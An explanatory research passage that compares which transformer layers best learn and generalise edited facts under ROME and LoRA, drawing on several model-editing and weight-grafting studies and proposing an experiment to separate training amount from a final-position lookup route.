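With ROME, edits generalised best at layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, and layer 1 had the best overall score in Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B has the same number of layers, yet in the LoRA experiments its late block learned and transferred facts better than its early one. The two methods differ in almost every respect:

| | ROME | LoRA in one block |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | One MLP output matrix | Matrices in eight neighbouring layers |
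| Key or position | Last token of the subject | Any position in the text |
| Source of the new value | A search for one vector that produces the answer | Training on eight examples for each of 25 facts |
| Facts | False facts about familiar subjects | Facts about invented subjects |
| Test | Is the new object more probable than the old one? | Does the model give the right answer? |

Some of these differences have little to do with the conflict. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained 160 versions of LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 factual questions. For each of the model's 32 layers, they trained five versions, changing only the whole layer, its attention, its MLP, or one of two MLP matrices. Nearly every version learned the answers almost perfectly. Accuracy on reworded questions was highest for layers 3–8, fell in the middle layers and had a smaller second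 peak around layers 20–25. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same overall pattern.

Early layers can therefore generalise best under ordinary training too, without ROME's formula. Yang and colleagues also required the models to generate the right answer, so ROME's lenient scoring isn't the cause.

They still recommend late layers for many edits. For LLaMA3-8B, they chose an MLP matrix in layer 22 because training there did less damage to general abilities such as arithmetic and translation. They expected more varied training examples to make up for the weaker generalisation. Two groups can thus agree about the measurements but call different layers "best" because they weigh this trade-off differently.

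*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) found that several editing algorithms generally worked better on MLP layers than on attention layers. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, updating a whole layer or a whole MLP generalised better than updating a single matrix, but preserved general abilities less well. These differences don't explain the reversal in depth, though, because the early peak did not depend on using the matrix that ROME edits.

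The best layer to edit can depend on how the new weights are found, even when the matrix stays the same. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the MLP output matrix that ROME edits and compared layers on 50 facts. They chose layer 1 in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J, counting from 0. When they limited the size of each weight change, they chose layer 0 in both models. Their criteria included how well an edit left neighbouring subjects unchanged, so these choices don't show where facts generalise best. Fine-tuning also responds to every position in the training text, so comparing it with ROME doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the position.

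*Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) also favoured early layers, getting clearly better results on CounterFact by training only layers 3–5 of GPT-J than by training all 28. With LoRA, by contrast, training all layers was far better for facts than training the early block. But the 2024 paper used full weight updates and varied training examples, and it compared early layers with all layers, not with a late block.

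### Two routes to a trained fact

The position of the change is a more promising explanation. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four models on invented facts about films and actors. Then, as each model processed a sentence, they used the trained weights at some positions and the original weights at the others. Unlike activation patching, this keeps the information already in the residual stream.

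Using the trained weights only at the first actor's name and at the final position restored nearly all of the trained model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. Sometimes one of the two places was enough. The model could retrieve the fact while processing the name, or at the final position after attention had brought information about the name there that did not yet include the fact.

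In Gemma and Llama 3, the second route depended largely on the attention output matrix and on the MLP layers in the last quarter of the model. Nief and colleagues found this route much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. These results are consistent with both of the findings that appear to conflict. ROME's edit has to use the first route because it stores its value under a key from the subject's name, and much of the early work on ROME used GPT-2 XL, where the second route is weaker. In Llama, a trained late block can also learn a lookup at the final position.

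Nief and colleagues trained the whole model before combining the weights, so their test did not compare depths directly. They also counted an answer as correct if it was among the top five tokens, and tested only single facts. But the results were similar for real actors, invented actors, and real films with shuffled casts, which contradicted facts the models might already know. The use of invented names alone is therefore unlikely to explain the LoRA results.

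### Learning a fact and generalising it

A second possible explanation is that the early LoRA block needed more training. Yang and colleagues compared rewordings after nearly every layer had learned the facts. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's experiments, the early block got only 32.4% of direct and reworded questions right, so it had little to transfer. They chose eight examples per fact because that was enough when every layer could change, but it may not be enough when only eight early layers can.

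The capacity controls don't settle this, because they changed the number of weights but not the amount of training. Early layers could be slower to learn facts through LoRA but generalise them well once learned. Late layers could also have a real advantage because they can use the route at the final position. Both explanations are conjecture, and both may be partly right.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations by training each block of layers until it answers the original questions equally well, then testing new wordings. If the early block matched the late block on the new wordings, the amount of training would explain much of the conflict. If it didn't, blocking the trained weights at the final position would show how much of the late block's advantage comes from a lookup there.

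The test should also include questions that require inferences from the fact. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, a model could use a new fact as the first step of an inference only if its early and middle layers had changed. A model trained only in its late layers might therefore name Lumo as Norvessa's capital however the question is worded, but fail to say which language people speak in Norvessa's capital, even if it can name the language people speak in Lumo.
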